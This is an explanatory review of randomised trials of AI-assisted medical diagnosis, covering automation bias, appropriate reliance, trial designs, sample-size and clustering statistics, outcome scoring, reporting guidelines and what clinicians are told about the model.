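# Randomised trials of AI-assisted diagnosis: clinician performance, automation bias and the effect of disclosing how the model works

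## What these trials test

In randomised trials of AI-assisted diagnosis, clinicians diagnose patients with or without advice from an artificial intelligence (AI) model, and researchers randomly assign which advice each clinician sees. The clinicians are mostly doctors, but sometimes nurse practitioners or physician assistants. They usually work from vignettes, which are written cases, often with images and test results, that stand in for live patients and let researchers give the same case to hundreds of people. Some trials compare clinicians who see the advice with clinicians who don't. In others, researchers deliberately add errors to the advice or vary what clinicians learn about the model before they use it.

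*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites an estimate that diagnostic error kills or permanently disables about 795,000 people in the United States each year. AI models that diagnose well on test cases could reduce this harm, but in ordinary practice the model advises and a clinician decides. Testing the model alone does not measure the decision the clinician makes after seeing its advice, which is what affects the patient.

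### One patient, two judgements

A hypothetical 74-year-old man is in hospital on high-flow oxygen because he has acute respiratory failure (his lungs can no longer get enough oxygen into his blood). Three common causes are pneumonia (a lung infection), heart failure (a weak heart lets fluid back up into the lungs) and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or COPD (lasting obstruction of the airways, often from smoking). Doctors treat pneumonia with antibiotics, heart failure with diuretics to remove excess fluid, and COPD with steroids.

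The causes are hard to tell apart. Early blood tests and chest X-rays are often ambiguous, as Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2021) note in *Combining chest X-rays and electronic health record (EHR) data using machine learning*, a preprint about a model built for this task. Of the 1,618 patients they studied, 155 had more than one of the three conditions. Even physicians who read the entire hospital record afterwards agreed only 78% of the time on whether pneumonia was a cause.

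A clinician reads the vignette of a patient with mild fever, swollen ankles, decades of smoking and haze at the base of both lungs on the X-ray. Her first judgement is a 70% chance of heart failure and a 30% chance of pneumonia. She then sees the AI advice, which gives pneumonia 80%, heart failure 25% and COPD 10%. (The figures need not add up to 100%, since the causes can coexist.) After reconsidering the fever, she makes her final judgement, raising pneumonia to 65% and adding antibiotics to her plan.

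Before the trial starts, researchers need to establish what each patient had, so that they can judge whether a clinician was right to change her mind. In these trials, a diagnosis often counts as right if it agrees with the judgement of a panel of physicians. Jabbour and colleagues, for example, asked physicians to rate each possible cause from 1 (very likely) to 4 (unlikely) and counted a cause as present if its average rating was below 2.5. The same group later gave vignettes of such patients to 457 clinicians, in a trial run in 2022 and 2023 that Malcom and Smith describe in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

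### Image classifiers and language models

The AI in this example is an image classifier. Developers train such a model on labelled examples, and it returns a fixed kind of output: a diagnosis, a probability, or sometimes a marked region of the image. Some classifiers also use other data. The most accurate version of the model that Jabbour and colleagues built combined the chest X-ray with 326 yes-or-no features from the patient's record, such as vital signs and laboratory results, and gave a probability for each cause. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) tested a classifier for photographs of the eardrum that showed clinicians only the name of the condition.

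Large language models (LLMs) such as GPT-4 are the other family. The clinician types in a case or a question, and the LLM writes an answer, typically a list of possible diagnoses with reasons. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave physicians access to GPT-4 in this way in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*.

This difference affects how a trial is designed. A classifier gives every clinician the same output for the same case, and a simple rule can mark that output right or wrong. An LLM's answer depends on what the clinician asks, and somebody has to grade it because it can be partly right. For example, it may list the correct diagnosis third, or give the correct diagnosis for a false reason.

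### Accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and the confidence interval

Accuracy is the share of judgements that are right. Suppose 100 patients have respiratory failure and pneumonia is the cause in 30. A model identifies pneumonia in 24 of those 30 and correctly rules it out in 42 of the other 70. It is right about 66 of the 100 patients, so its accuracy is 66%.

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model classifies as having it, here 24 of 30, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the model classifies as not having it, here 42 of 70, or 60%. These figures are invented, but they are close to the 81% sensitivity and 60% specificity for pneumonia of Jabbour and colleagues' combined model.

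Accuracy alone can mislead when a disease is rare. COPD was a cause in only 137 of the 1,618 patients in that study, so a model that never named COPD would have been correct for about 92% of them, with a sensitivity of zero. When a model gives a probability, someone has to choose the cut-off above which it counts as a "yes". A lower cut-off catches more disease but causes more false alarms, so sensitivity rises as specificity falls.

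A confidence interval shows how far a result might move with a different sample. The eardrum classifier was right about the main diagnosis on 95 of 100 images, and Yi and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 90% to 99%. If they drew new sets of images many times and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true accuracy. An interval reflects only the variation included in its calculation. Yi and colleagues resampled images but not clinicians, so their intervals for the 13 clinicians in the study don't show how another 13 would have done.

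Trials usually report gains in percentage points, the plain difference between two percentages. A rise from 73% to 76% is 3 percentage points.

### Four combinations of right and wrong

Suppose the invented patient has only pneumonia, and the clinician and the AI both diagnose it. She should keep her answer, and the advice can do little except make her more confident. Her final answer also can't show whether she relied on the advice, because her first judgement already agreed with it, a problem the preprint *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out.

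Suppose a patient has pneumonia. If the clinician favours heart failure and the AI suggests pneumonia, she should switch to the AI's diagnosis. Researchers call it under-reliance if she rejects this correct advice. If she favours pneumonia and the AI suggests heart failure, she should keep her diagnosis, and following the AI would be over-reliance. One possible reason for following it is automation bias, which means accepting advice too readily because it comes from a machine, though in many trials the term covers any harm caused by wrong advice.

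The hardest case is when the clinician and the AI are both wrong. The clinician should doubt both answers and return to the evidence, but if the AI has made the same mistake, its advice seems to support hers. Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024) call the resulting wrong diagnosis a "false confirmation error" in *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors*. With three possible causes, the clinician and the AI can also make different mistakes, and their disagreement at least gives her a reason to look again.

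Two studies of skin lesions show how often each combination arises. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment from the summer of 2023 in which 223 dermatologists each judged 24 lesions as benign or malignant, saw the AI's advice, and could then revise their judgement. The researchers deliberately made the advice wrong for 5 of the 24 lesions. Wies and colleagues counted the same combinations in data first published in 2024, from 109 physicians who classified lesions as melanomas or moles, first unaided and then, in a later session, with an AI that gave explanations as well as advice.

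| First judgement | AI advice | Good use of the advice | Right in the end, Küper and colleagues | Right in the end, Wies and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Keep the answer | 2,847 of 2,853 (99.8%) | 795 of 853 (93%) |
| Wrong | Right | Switch to the advice | 139 of 1,384 (10%) | 199 of 359 (55%) |
| Right | Wrong | Keep the answer, reject the advice | 487 of 569 (86%) | 82 of 146 (56%) |
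| Wrong | Wrong | Doubt both and look again | 3 of 546 (0.5%) | 19 of 150 (13%) |

The dermatologists in the 2023 experiment mostly kept their first answers, whether they were right and the AI was wrong or the other way round. The physicians in the other study followed correct advice far more often, but they also gave up 44% of their correct answers when the AI was wrong. Part of this difference is probably due to the set-up, because the dermatologists saw the advice next to their own first answer, whereas the other physicians assessed each lesion afresh at least two weeks later. Those physicians also abandoned 58 correct answers that the AI shared, which looks more like the ordinary variation between two readings than a response to advice.

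### Three separate questions

Asking whether a diagnostic AI "works" may mean asking any of three questions: how accurate the AI is alone, how accurate clinicians are when they use it, and whether they follow it at the right times. Researchers can measure the AI's accuracy alone by running it on cases with known answers, without clinicians. To assess clinicians' accuracy with the AI, researchers need to compare clinicians who have its advice with clinicians who do not. To learn whether clinicians follow the advice at the right times, researchers need each clinician's judgement on each case, ideally from both before and after the advice.

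An AI's high score when working alone is little guide to how well clinicians will do with it. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Physicians scored 76% with access to it and 74% without, according to Sánchez, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The eardrum classifier alone scored a similar 95% on its main task, but junior residents who used it rose from 54% to 87% and professors from 79% to 90%. The tasks were very different, and the eardrum study was not randomised, so its gains are weaker evidence of the AI's effect. Still, nobody could have predicted such different gains from the two AIs' own scores.

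The skin-lesion studies show the same thing with AIs that were closer in accuracy. The AI was right on 79% of judgements in one study and 80% in the other. Clinicians' accuracy rose by 1 percentage point in the first, to 65%, and by about 6 points in the second, to 73%. In the second study, physicians corrected 199 errors after correct advice and changed 64 right answers to wrong ones after incorrect advice (see table). Their other changes reduced the gain slightly.

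The AI's accuracy is not an upper limit either. In both studies, a clinician who resolved every disagreement with the AI correctly would have reached about 90% accuracy, ten percentage points above the AI. Human–AI teams seldom come close to that. An earlier meta-analysis of 74 studies, not confined to medicine, found that people and AI together did not, on average, outperform the better of the two alone. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a preprint that re-analysed those studies, attributes this to experimental designs that paid too little attention to how people learn.

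Accuracy with the AI does not show whether clinicians followed it at the right times. A dermatologist who copied the AI on every lesion in the 2023 experiment, without judging its advice, would have scored 79%, far above the real average of 65%, but would have accepted all five planted errors. Researchers call the ability to follow right advice and reject wrong advice appropriate reliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a preprint review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) argue that neither final accuracy nor how often people agree with the AI captures this ability. Trust is an attitude, usually measured by questionnaire, while reliance is what the clinician does.

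Counting how often physicians agree with an AI's wrong diagnoses overstates how much they rely on it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 trial, an AI suggested diagnoses during consultations, but the researchers hid its suggestions from physicians in one arm. When the AI was wrong, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis in 57% of consultations if they could see the suggestion and in 40% if they could not. Some cases evidently lead physicians and the AI to the same mistake independently, so only the excess over 40% could be due to reliance. The trial was too small to establish that excess with confidence.

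Published studies cover the three questions unevenly. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, found 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, of which 36 also reported the AI alone. Accuracy was the main measure in 39 of the 73 diagnostic studies with a measurable outcome. The others mainly measured sensitivity, time, agreement between readers or a related statistic, none of which measures whether clinicians followed the AI's advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong.

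### What clinicians can learn about the model

A clinician who disagrees with an AI has to decide which of them to believe, and facts about the model might help. These facts are model properties, and showing them to clinicians is disclosure. Trials have worked with five kinds:

- Overall accuracy: "this AI is right on about 80% of lesions", as Küper and colleagues told their dermatologists at the start.
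- Confidence in this case: the AI puts this particular lesion at 83% likely to be malignant.
- Known faults: the model rates pneumonia as highly likely whenever the patient is 80 or older, an example that Malcom and Smith give of a fault built in on purpose.
- Training data: the model learned from patients at one Michigan medical centre in 2017 and 2018, 84% of them white.
- Basis of the output: a heat map colours the parts of the chest X-ray that most influenced the result.

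Accuracy, faults and training data describe the model as a whole, and a clinician has to work out what they imply for a particular patient. A model trained on data from a single hospital, for instance, may perform differently elsewhere. The model that Jabbour and colleagues built maintained its performance on heart failure at a Boston hospital but did slightly worse on pneumonia. Confidence and the basis of the output change from case to case, so they could help a clinician identify which advice to reject, but only if they reflect whether the advice is correct. An AI's "83%" is informative if about 83 in 100 lesions given that score prove malignant. The AI's apparent confidence in the dermatology experiment was uninformative because the researchers had set it at random within a narrow band.

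## How a trial isolates the effect of AI advice

The effect of AI advice on a diagnosis is the difference between what a clinician decides with the advice and what the same clinician would have decided about the same patient without it. Researchers can't observe both decisions, because a clinician can't see the same case fresh twice. Instead, they compare clinicians' average accuracy with and without the advice, keeping everything else as similar as possible.

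A trial of AI advice needs a control group, because clinicians may improve on their earlier answers without the AI. The preprint *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested RaDaR, an LLM that suggests rare diseases. Physicians first diagnosed five cases from their own knowledge, then reassessed them with either RaDaR and the internet or the internet alone. Accuracy rose from 13% to 49% with RaDaR and from 11.5% to 28% without it. The final gap of 21 percentage points between the groups is a better estimate of what RaDaR added than the 36-point rise in the RaDaR group, because searching and a second look helped a good deal even without RaDaR.

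### Different clinicians in each arm

In a parallel-arm trial, researchers randomly assign each clinician to one condition throughout. Goh and colleagues let 25 physicians use GPT-4 along with their usual reference sources, while another 25 used only the usual sources. Because assignment is random, the groups should differ in skill only by chance, and such differences tend to shrink as the groups grow.

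With 25 physicians in each arm, the groups can still differ by chance, so researchers often balance known differences in advance. Goh and colleagues randomised fully trained physicians and residents separately. Chen and colleagues grouped physicians by department and experience, randomised them in pairs with one member going to each arm, and gave both members the same five cases.

This design assigns each clinician to only one condition, so what they learn from the AI cannot affect the results without it. Its main drawback is that differences in skill between clinicians make the comparison less precise. Dropout can also undo the randomisation. Chen and colleagues enrolled 84 physicians, with a target of 42 per arm, but analysed only the 40 control physicians and 36 RaDaR physicians who finished. If some physicians gave up because they struggled with RaDaR, leaving them out would make it look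 better than it is. Goh and colleagues used the usual safeguard, an intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps all participants in the groups they were randomly assigned to.

Parallel-arm trials of LLMs usually randomise access to the AI rather than its use, so physicians who ignore it shrink the measured effect. Goh and colleagues saved transcripts to check for this, and all 22 physicians whose transcripts were available had used GPT-4.

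### The same clinicians under both conditions

In a crossover trial, each clinician works both with and without the AI, in a randomised order. Each clinician's general skill affects both conditions equally and cancels out in the comparison, so the trial needs fewer clinicians.

Clinicians who read the same cases twice may remember them, so researchers leave a gap of some weeks, called a washout, between readings. The washout reduces memory of particular cases but doesn't remove learning. A clinician who reads with the AI first may learn to look for a sign she used to miss and then do better in her unaided session, which makes the AI's effect look smaller. Randomising the order balances out the effect of ordinary practice, which improves whichever session comes second, but it can't correct for what clinicians learn only from using the AI. Researchers can also give each clinician different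 cases with and without the AI, and rotate the cases among clinicians so that no case is always read with help.

A crossover trial has to vary whether participants work with or without AI first, so a gap between the two is not enough. In the data of Wies and colleagues, all the physicians worked unaided first, so any improvement from practice would count as an effect of the AI.

Comparing two readings can also mislead researchers about which clinicians benefit most. Suppose two clinicians each have a 70% chance of diagnosing any case correctly. On ten cases, one happens to get five right and the other nine. On a second reading both should get about seven, so the "weaker" clinician seems to gain two cases and the "stronger" one seems to lose two, even if the AI did nothing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Researchers can avoid it by measuring skill on one set of cases and the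 AI's effect on another.

### Before and after the advice in one sitting

In many trials, including that of Küper and colleagues, participants make one judgement just before seeing the advice and another just after. Researchers can then see which judgements changed and in which direction.

In the simplest before-and-after design, every clinician answers unaided first and then again with the advice, so the presence of advice is not randomised. The clinician also gets a second look at the case, and she may be reluctant to change an answer she has already given. Researchers can measure the effect of the second look by adding a control group that also answers twice, as Chen and colleagues did. They can also randomise something else, such as which cases come with wrong advice.

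### Varying the advice and its presentation together

A factorial trial varies two or more things at once and tests every combination. Suppose researchers give 400 clinicians either right or wrong advice about the patient with respiratory failure, with or without a heat map, so that 100 clinicians see each combination. The invented results are:

| | No heat map | Heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 80% correct | 84% correct |
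| Wrong advice | 50% correct | 46% correct |

The heat map helps by 4 points when the advice is right and harms by 4 when it is wrong, so its average effect over all 400 clinicians is zero. This would happen if the heat map simply made the advice more persuasive. Its effect depends on whether the advice is right, which researchers call an interaction, and only a trial that includes all four combinations can reveal it. The interaction here is the 8-point gap between the heat map's two effects. The estimate of that gap has twice the standard error (the typical size of chance error) of the estimate of the heat map's average effect, so detecting an interaction as reliably as an average effect of the same size takes four times as many clinicians.

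*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) used a related design for treatment decisions. The researchers asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure to patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each doctor saw 16 patients from a set of 24, with different patients in each of four conditions: no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, the AI's dose, and the AI's dose with an explanation. The researchers call the design multi-factorial, but it does not fully cross two factors, because no doctor saw other doctors' doses with an explanation. Unusually and usefully, the trial included a condition with other doctors' doses, which helps to separate the influence of an AI from that of any second opinion.

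### Randomising patients or clinics

All of these designs randomise clinicians, or the cases and advice that clinicians see. In ordinary care, researchers can instead randomise patients, so that the software displays advice for only some of them. Such a trial can measure effects on tests, treatment and patients' health, which a vignette study can't. But the same clinicians then treat patients in both arms, and they may apply what they have learned from the AI to patients for whom they get no advice. This would make the arms more alike and hide part of the effect.

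Randomising whole clinics largely avoids this problem, but it requires many clinics. Patients at one clinic share its doctors, equipment and habits, so a trial with one clinic in each arm can't separate the AI's effect from other differences between the two clinics, however many patients they treat.

In live trials, researchers also don't know the correct diagnoses in advance, as they do with vignettes. An AI might prompt doctors to order more CT scans, which would reveal pneumonias that doctors in the other arm never find. Researchers need to check for disease in the same way in both arms, or the AI will affect the diagnoses used to judge doctors as well as the ones doctors make.

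### What "multi-centre" can mean

Researchers call a trial multi-centre if they recruit clinicians or take cases from many hospitals, or treat patients at many sites. Recruiting clinicians from many hospitals makes the results more representative of clinicians in general, but the range of patients widens only if the cases or patients also come from several sites.

The physicians in the RaDaR trial came from 28 hospitals, but all 50 cases came from one, Peking Union Medical College Hospital. This could matter a lot because RaDaR's accuracy varied between hospitals. When Chen and colleagues tested RaDaR alone, its five suggestions included the right disease for 67% of patients at Peking Union, 84% at Xijing Hospital and 48% at KK Women's and Children's Hospital in Singapore. Some of these samples were small (27 patients at Xijing), and the hospitals treat different diseases. Still, physicians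 would probably gain less from RaDaR at hospitals where its suggestions include the right disease less often.

Every patient in the trial had a rare disease, so the results can't show how often RaDaR would lead physicians to suspect a rare disease in someone with a common one. In most clinics, nearly all patients have common diseases.

### What the control group has

The result of a trial depends as much on the control condition as on the AI. Four kinds of control are common in this field, and in some of them every participant receives AI advice, as in two LLM trials. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint about a 2025 trial in Pakistan, compared physicians who saw ChatGPT-4o's unaltered advice with physicians whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of six vignettes. A 2026 preprint by Sheikh and Alizai tested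 whether physicians judge an LLM's advice better when given a "nudge" that shows the LLM's accuracy and colour-codes its confidence in each case.

| Control group has | What the comparison shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | Whether advice improves on the clinician's own knowledge | Küper and colleagues (first judgements) |
| Usual reference sources | Whether the AI adds to what clinicians already use | Goh and colleagues; Chen and colleagues |
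| Error-free AI advice | How much harm errors do to clinicians who have an AI | *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* |
| AI advice without a disclosure | Whether the disclosure changes what clinicians do with the advice | Nagendran and colleagues; Sheikh and Alizai |

Comparing doctors who use AI with doctors who have no aid tends to overstate the AI's benefit, since few doctors work without a search engine or a reference book. Letting the control group use its usual sources gives a fairer test of whether a hospital should buy the AI, but it makes it harder to keep that group free of AI. Both Goh and colleagues and Chen and colleagues told their control groups not to use LLMs. Goh and colleagues had staff supervise the sessions, whereas Chen and colleagues' physicians answered on a web platform, where such a rule is hard to enforce.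 Search engines that place AI-written answers above their results can also expose control groups to AI.

Error-free advice is the right control for measuring the harm of an error, but it can't show whether clinicians would do better without the AI. Physicians in the Pakistani trial scored about 14 points lower with the flawed advice than with the unaltered advice. No group worked without ChatGPT, so the physicians given flawed advice may still have done better than they would have alone. Likewise, clinicians can do better with AI advice and a disclosure than with the advice alone, but worse with either than with a textbook.

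### How many clinicians

Before a trial, researchers calculate how many participants they need from four numbers: the smallest difference they want to detect, the spread of scores, the risk of a false positive they accept, and the power. Power is the chance that the trial will produce a statistically significant result if the difference is real. For two equal groups, the usual approximation is

n per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

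The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false positive and the 0.84 to 80% power. Chen and colleagues wanted to detect a difference of 16 percentage points and, based on a pilot study, expected a standard deviation of 24. That gives 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (24 ÷ 16)², or 35.3, which they report as 35 physicians per arm. They expected about 15% to drop out, so they set a target of 42 per arm (35 ÷ 0.85 = 41.2, rounded up).

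Halving the difference to be detected would quadruple the number needed, to about 141 per arm. A trial of this size could therefore easily miss an 8-point benefit, so a non-significant result would not show that the AI is useless.

The number of cases each physician diagnoses also affects how many physicians the trial needs. Each physician's score is the percentage of five cases diagnosed correctly, so it can only be a multiple of 20%. Even if every physician had a 50% chance of getting each case right, luck alone would give these scores a standard deviation of about 22 points, almost the 24 that Chen and colleagues assumed. With 20 cases each, luck would contribute about 11 points, and the trial would need fewer physicians.

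### Why 264 answers are not 264 observations

In the Pakistani trial, 44 physicians each received six vignettes, giving up to 264 answers. These answers are not independent, because a physician who does well on one vignette tends to do well on the others. Researchers can partly predict a physician's sixth answer from the first five, so they learn less from it than from a new physician's answer.

The design effect measures this loss. It equals 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per physician and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between physicians. If ρ is 0.2, an assumed value, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2, so the 264 answers carry as much information as 132 independent ones. Treating all 264 as independent would make confidence intervals about 30% too narrow and produce too many false positives.

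Goh and colleagues allowed for clustering when they planned their trial. To detect a difference of 8 points with a standard deviation of 16.2, they needed about 64 independent cases per arm by the formula above. They assumed that ρ was between 0.05 and 0.15. At 0.15, with five cases per physician, the design effect is 1.6, which raises the requirement to 103 cases per arm, or 206 in all. They planned for 200 to 250 cases and got 244.

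Giving the same physicians more cases brings diminishing returns. If the correlation between answers from the same physician (ρ) is 0.2, 44 physicians can never provide more information than 220 independent answers (44 ÷ 0.2), even if each reads thousands of cases.

### Why six cases are few

The design effect does not account for variation from the choice of cases, which are also a sample. An AI that helps with one patient may be useless or harmful with another. Goh and colleagues chose their six vignettes from a set of 105, and a different six might have given a different result.

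Suppose the AI's true benefit varies between cases with a standard deviation of 20 points and between clinicians with a standard deviation of 15. Ignoring other sources of chance, the standard error of the average benefit is

√(15² ÷ number of clinicians + 20² ÷ number of cases)

With 44 clinicians and six cases, this comes to 8.5 points. Recruiting 440 clinicians lowers it only to 8.2, because the uncertainty from having six cases remains. Keeping the 44 clinicians and using 60 cases lowers it to 3.4. (The cases must be a fair sample of the patients of interest for the formula to hold, and researchers usually pick vignettes by hand.)

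Radiology researchers developed multi-reader multi-case analysis for this situation. In the standard set-up, every reader judges every case with and without the AI. The analysis estimates how much results vary between readers, between cases and between combinations of the two, and includes this variation in the confidence interval. It treats readers and cases as random samples from larger populations, so the interval applies to similar readers and cases that the trial did not include.

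Mixed-effects models serve the same purpose more flexibly and can handle trials in which clinicians read different cases or leave some unfinished. Goh and colleagues' model had a random effect for each physician, to allow for skill, and one for each case, to allow for difficulty, although difficulty was much the same in both arms because they had the same six vignettes. How much the AI helps can also vary from case to case. This variation matters more for generalising, and a model needs a separate term for it. Goh and colleagues describe no such term, so their interval, from 4 points worse to 8 points better, probably understates the uncertainty about other cases.

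In a simpler analysis, Chen and colleagues reduced each physician's five answers to one score and compared the scores with a t-test, a standard test of the difference between two averages. This correctly accounts for clustering by physician but treats the cases as fixed.

### How researchers score the answers

The simplest outcome is whether the clinician's top diagnosis is right, but someone still has to decide what counts as right. Chen and colleagues had two reviewers grade each answer from 0 to 4 and counted scores of 2 ("closely related") or higher as correct. They describe their measure in two ways, once as giving the correct final diagnosis and once as including it in a list of possible diagnoses, which is easier to achieve.

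Goh and colleagues wrote a rubric because they thought a right-or-wrong score missed too much of a physician's reasoning. Physicians named three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps, such as tests. The final diagnosis earned at most 2 points, while the findings could earn up to 12. A physician who reasoned well but chose the wrong disease could therefore still score well. Such a rubric can detect an improvement in reasoning that doesn't change the diagnosis, but it may also reward the fluent lists of findings that LLMs produce easily.

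Rubrics also need graders, who disagree. Goh and colleagues had two physicians score each case and discuss any scores that differed by more than 10%. Their agreement was 0.66 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The Pakistani trial used a rubric as its main measure and the top diagnosis as a secondary one.

Time per case is a common secondary outcome, because an AI that doesn't improve accuracy might still save time. A time limit complicates the measurement. Physicians in the GPT-4 trial had an hour for up to six cases and typically completed five. They saw the cases in random order, so slow physicians did not all miss the same ones.

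Harm is the hardest outcome to measure with vignettes, because no real patient is treated. Researchers use substitutes, such as a missed dangerous disease or a wrong diagnosis held with high confidence. Chen and colleagues asked physicians how sure they were and found that wrong answers were more often given with high confidence in the RaDaR arm. Where no correct answer exists, researchers may only be able to measure influence. Nagendran and colleagues studied sepsis, where there was no agreed correct dose for their patients, so they measured how far advice shifted prescriptions from those of doctors without it. A larger shift could be good or bad for the patient.

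### What authors should report

CONSORT is a checklist of what authors should report about any randomised trial. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) added 14 items for AI, known as CONSORT-AI. Under these items, authors should state which version of the AI they used, what data went into it, how they handled poor or missing data, what the AI displayed, and how its output contributed to decisions. They should describe the skills, training and instructions that users needed. They should also analyse the AI's errors or explain why they did not, and say whether others can access the AI or its code.

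The model version matters especially for LLMs, because companies update them often and a later trial of "ChatGPT" may test a different model. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, a review of 65 trials published after the CONSORT-AI reporting guideline, found that the typical trial met 90% of the guideline, but that authors consistently under-reported the version and access to the AI or its code. Authors reported using the guideline in only 10 of the 65 trials. Goh and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both cite the general CONSORT checklist rather than CONSORT-AI.

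DECIDE-AI covers an earlier stage, when clinicians first try an AI on a small scale in live care. According to Vasey (2022), 151 experts from 18 countries helped to agree on its 27 items. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, a review that scores eye studies against the checklist, reproduces some of these items, under which authors should describe the intended patients and users, current standard practice, and where the AI would fit into care. DECIDE-AI doesn't strictly apply to most of the trials described here, because they use vignettes rather than live care.

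Neither guideline deals much with what clinicians know about the model. CONSORT-AI's request for training and instructions would cover a statement of the AI's overall accuracy, but no item specifically mentions one. The DECIDE-AI experts considered items on whether users can interpret the output and whether they trust the AI, but left both out. *New reporting guidelines for healthcare AIs released*, an article from HealthManagement, reports that they did so because an AI's clinical value may not depend on whether users can interpret it, and because there is no accepted way to measure trust in a clinical AI.

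The general checklist has since changed. ECRIN's *CONSORT 2025 statement*, a summary by a European clinical-research network, lists 30 items, including new ones on data sharing, missing data, harms and how researchers delivered the intervention. The abstract of the *CONSORT 2025 statement* itself says that lead authors from three earlier extensions, on harms, outcomes and non-drug treatments, advised on the revision. It does not list CONSORT-AI among those extensions. CONSORT-AI still follows the 2010 numbering, so authors who use it with the 2025 checklist have to match the items themselves.

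## What clinicians and assessors are not told about the model

In a drug trial, researchers can give the control group a dummy pill that looks like the real one, so that neither patients nor doctors know who is taking the drug. This is called blinding, or masking in most trial registries. AI advice has no equivalent of the dummy pill, because a clinician can see whether a list of diagnoses is on her screen, and in an LLM trial she knows whether she may open the chatbot. *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, a small Japanese trial, therefore describes its design as "open-label". Half of its physicians read written cases with an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses, and half read the cases without the list.

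Knowing which arm of a trial they are in can change how hard participants work. Physicians without the AI may try harder to show that they don't need it, or lose interest because others got the new tool. Because researchers can't remove this effect afterwards, many give every participant advice and withhold some information about it.

### What researchers can still hide

- The hypothesis: clinicians may know that they are testing an AI without knowing that the researchers want to see whether they follow its mistakes.
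- Planted errors: clinicians may not know that the researchers altered some of the advice.
- The error rate: clinicians may know that the AI is fallible but not how often it is wrong.
- Simulation: the "AI" may be a set of answers that researchers wrote in advance.
- The source: clinicians may not know whether a machine or a person produced the advice.
- The trial arm: the people who grade the answers may not know which answers came from clinicians with AI.

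The first five withhold information from clinicians. The last applies to assessors and is the easiest to arrange, because they need to see only the written answers.

### Who knew what in seven trials

According to a trial registry entry republished on the website Syfrah, each clinician in the respiratory-failure trial by Jabbour and colleagues saw AI predictions for six vignettes, three from a standard model and three from a model with a built-in fault. Depending on the trial arm, the faulty model rated heart failure as highly likely in every patient with a body mass index of 30 or more, pneumonia in every patient aged 80 or over, or COPD whenever the researchers had applied a filter to the X-ray. Clinicians did not know which type of model they were seeing, and they had little chance of working out the faulty model's rule from three cases.

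In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues hid the source of diagnostic advice from 265 physicians. Each physician received eight chest X-rays with findings and a diagnosis prepared by human experts. Some read that the advice came from CHEST-AI, a deep-learning model, and others that it came from Dr S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. Both descriptions included a performance record "on par with experts in the field", so the groups differed only in the label. Each physician saw the same label throughout, because the researchers thought seeing both might lead them to adjust their ratings to fit their existing views of AI.

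For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard reporting scale. A "purported AI system" suggested a category for each. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a newly developed AI product, according to Sánchez, and the first ten cases served to make it credible.

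The table compares these three trials with four others. One is a 2022 experiment in which 220 physicians read chest X-rays with a fictional assistant called ChestAId. Another is a 2024 study of 140 radiologists that used a real model. The registry records of the Pakistani trial come from Syfrah (2025) and *Trust or Verify?* (2025), an entry in the American Economic Association's RCT Registry.

| Trial | What clinicians knew or were told | What researchers concealed from clinicians | What assessors knew |
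|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory failure, from the record on Syfrah | The AI's score for each diagnosis, with a heat map in some arms; no mention of a stated accuracy | Whether a standard or a biased model made the prediction | No masking listed; researchers compared answers with reference diagnoses |
| Gaube and colleagues | Advice came from an AI or a radiologist, either one as good as experts | Human experts prepared all of it, and two of eight cases had wrong advice | A fixed rule scored the answers |
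| Dratsch and colleagues | Suggestions came from an AI | The AI was simulated; the abstract does not mention whether readers expected errors | Not stated in the abstract |
| ChestAId experiment | The AI performed about as well as experts and gave its confidence in each case | Radiologists prepared the advice and explanations, two of eight cases had wrong advice, and the confidence figures were random | No masking described |
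| Pakistani trial of ChatGPT-4o, from Syfrah and AEA RCT Registry | Recommendations came from ChatGPT-4o; all physicians had training in checking such output | Not stated in either record, though one arm had planted errors in three of six vignettes | Not told the arm |
| Goh and colleagues | Whether they could use GPT-4 | No concealment about the model described; GPT-4 was real and unaltered | Not told the physician's identity or arm |
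| Study of 140 radiologists | Training on the AI, with example predictions from the same model | No planted errors or simulation described | No masking described |

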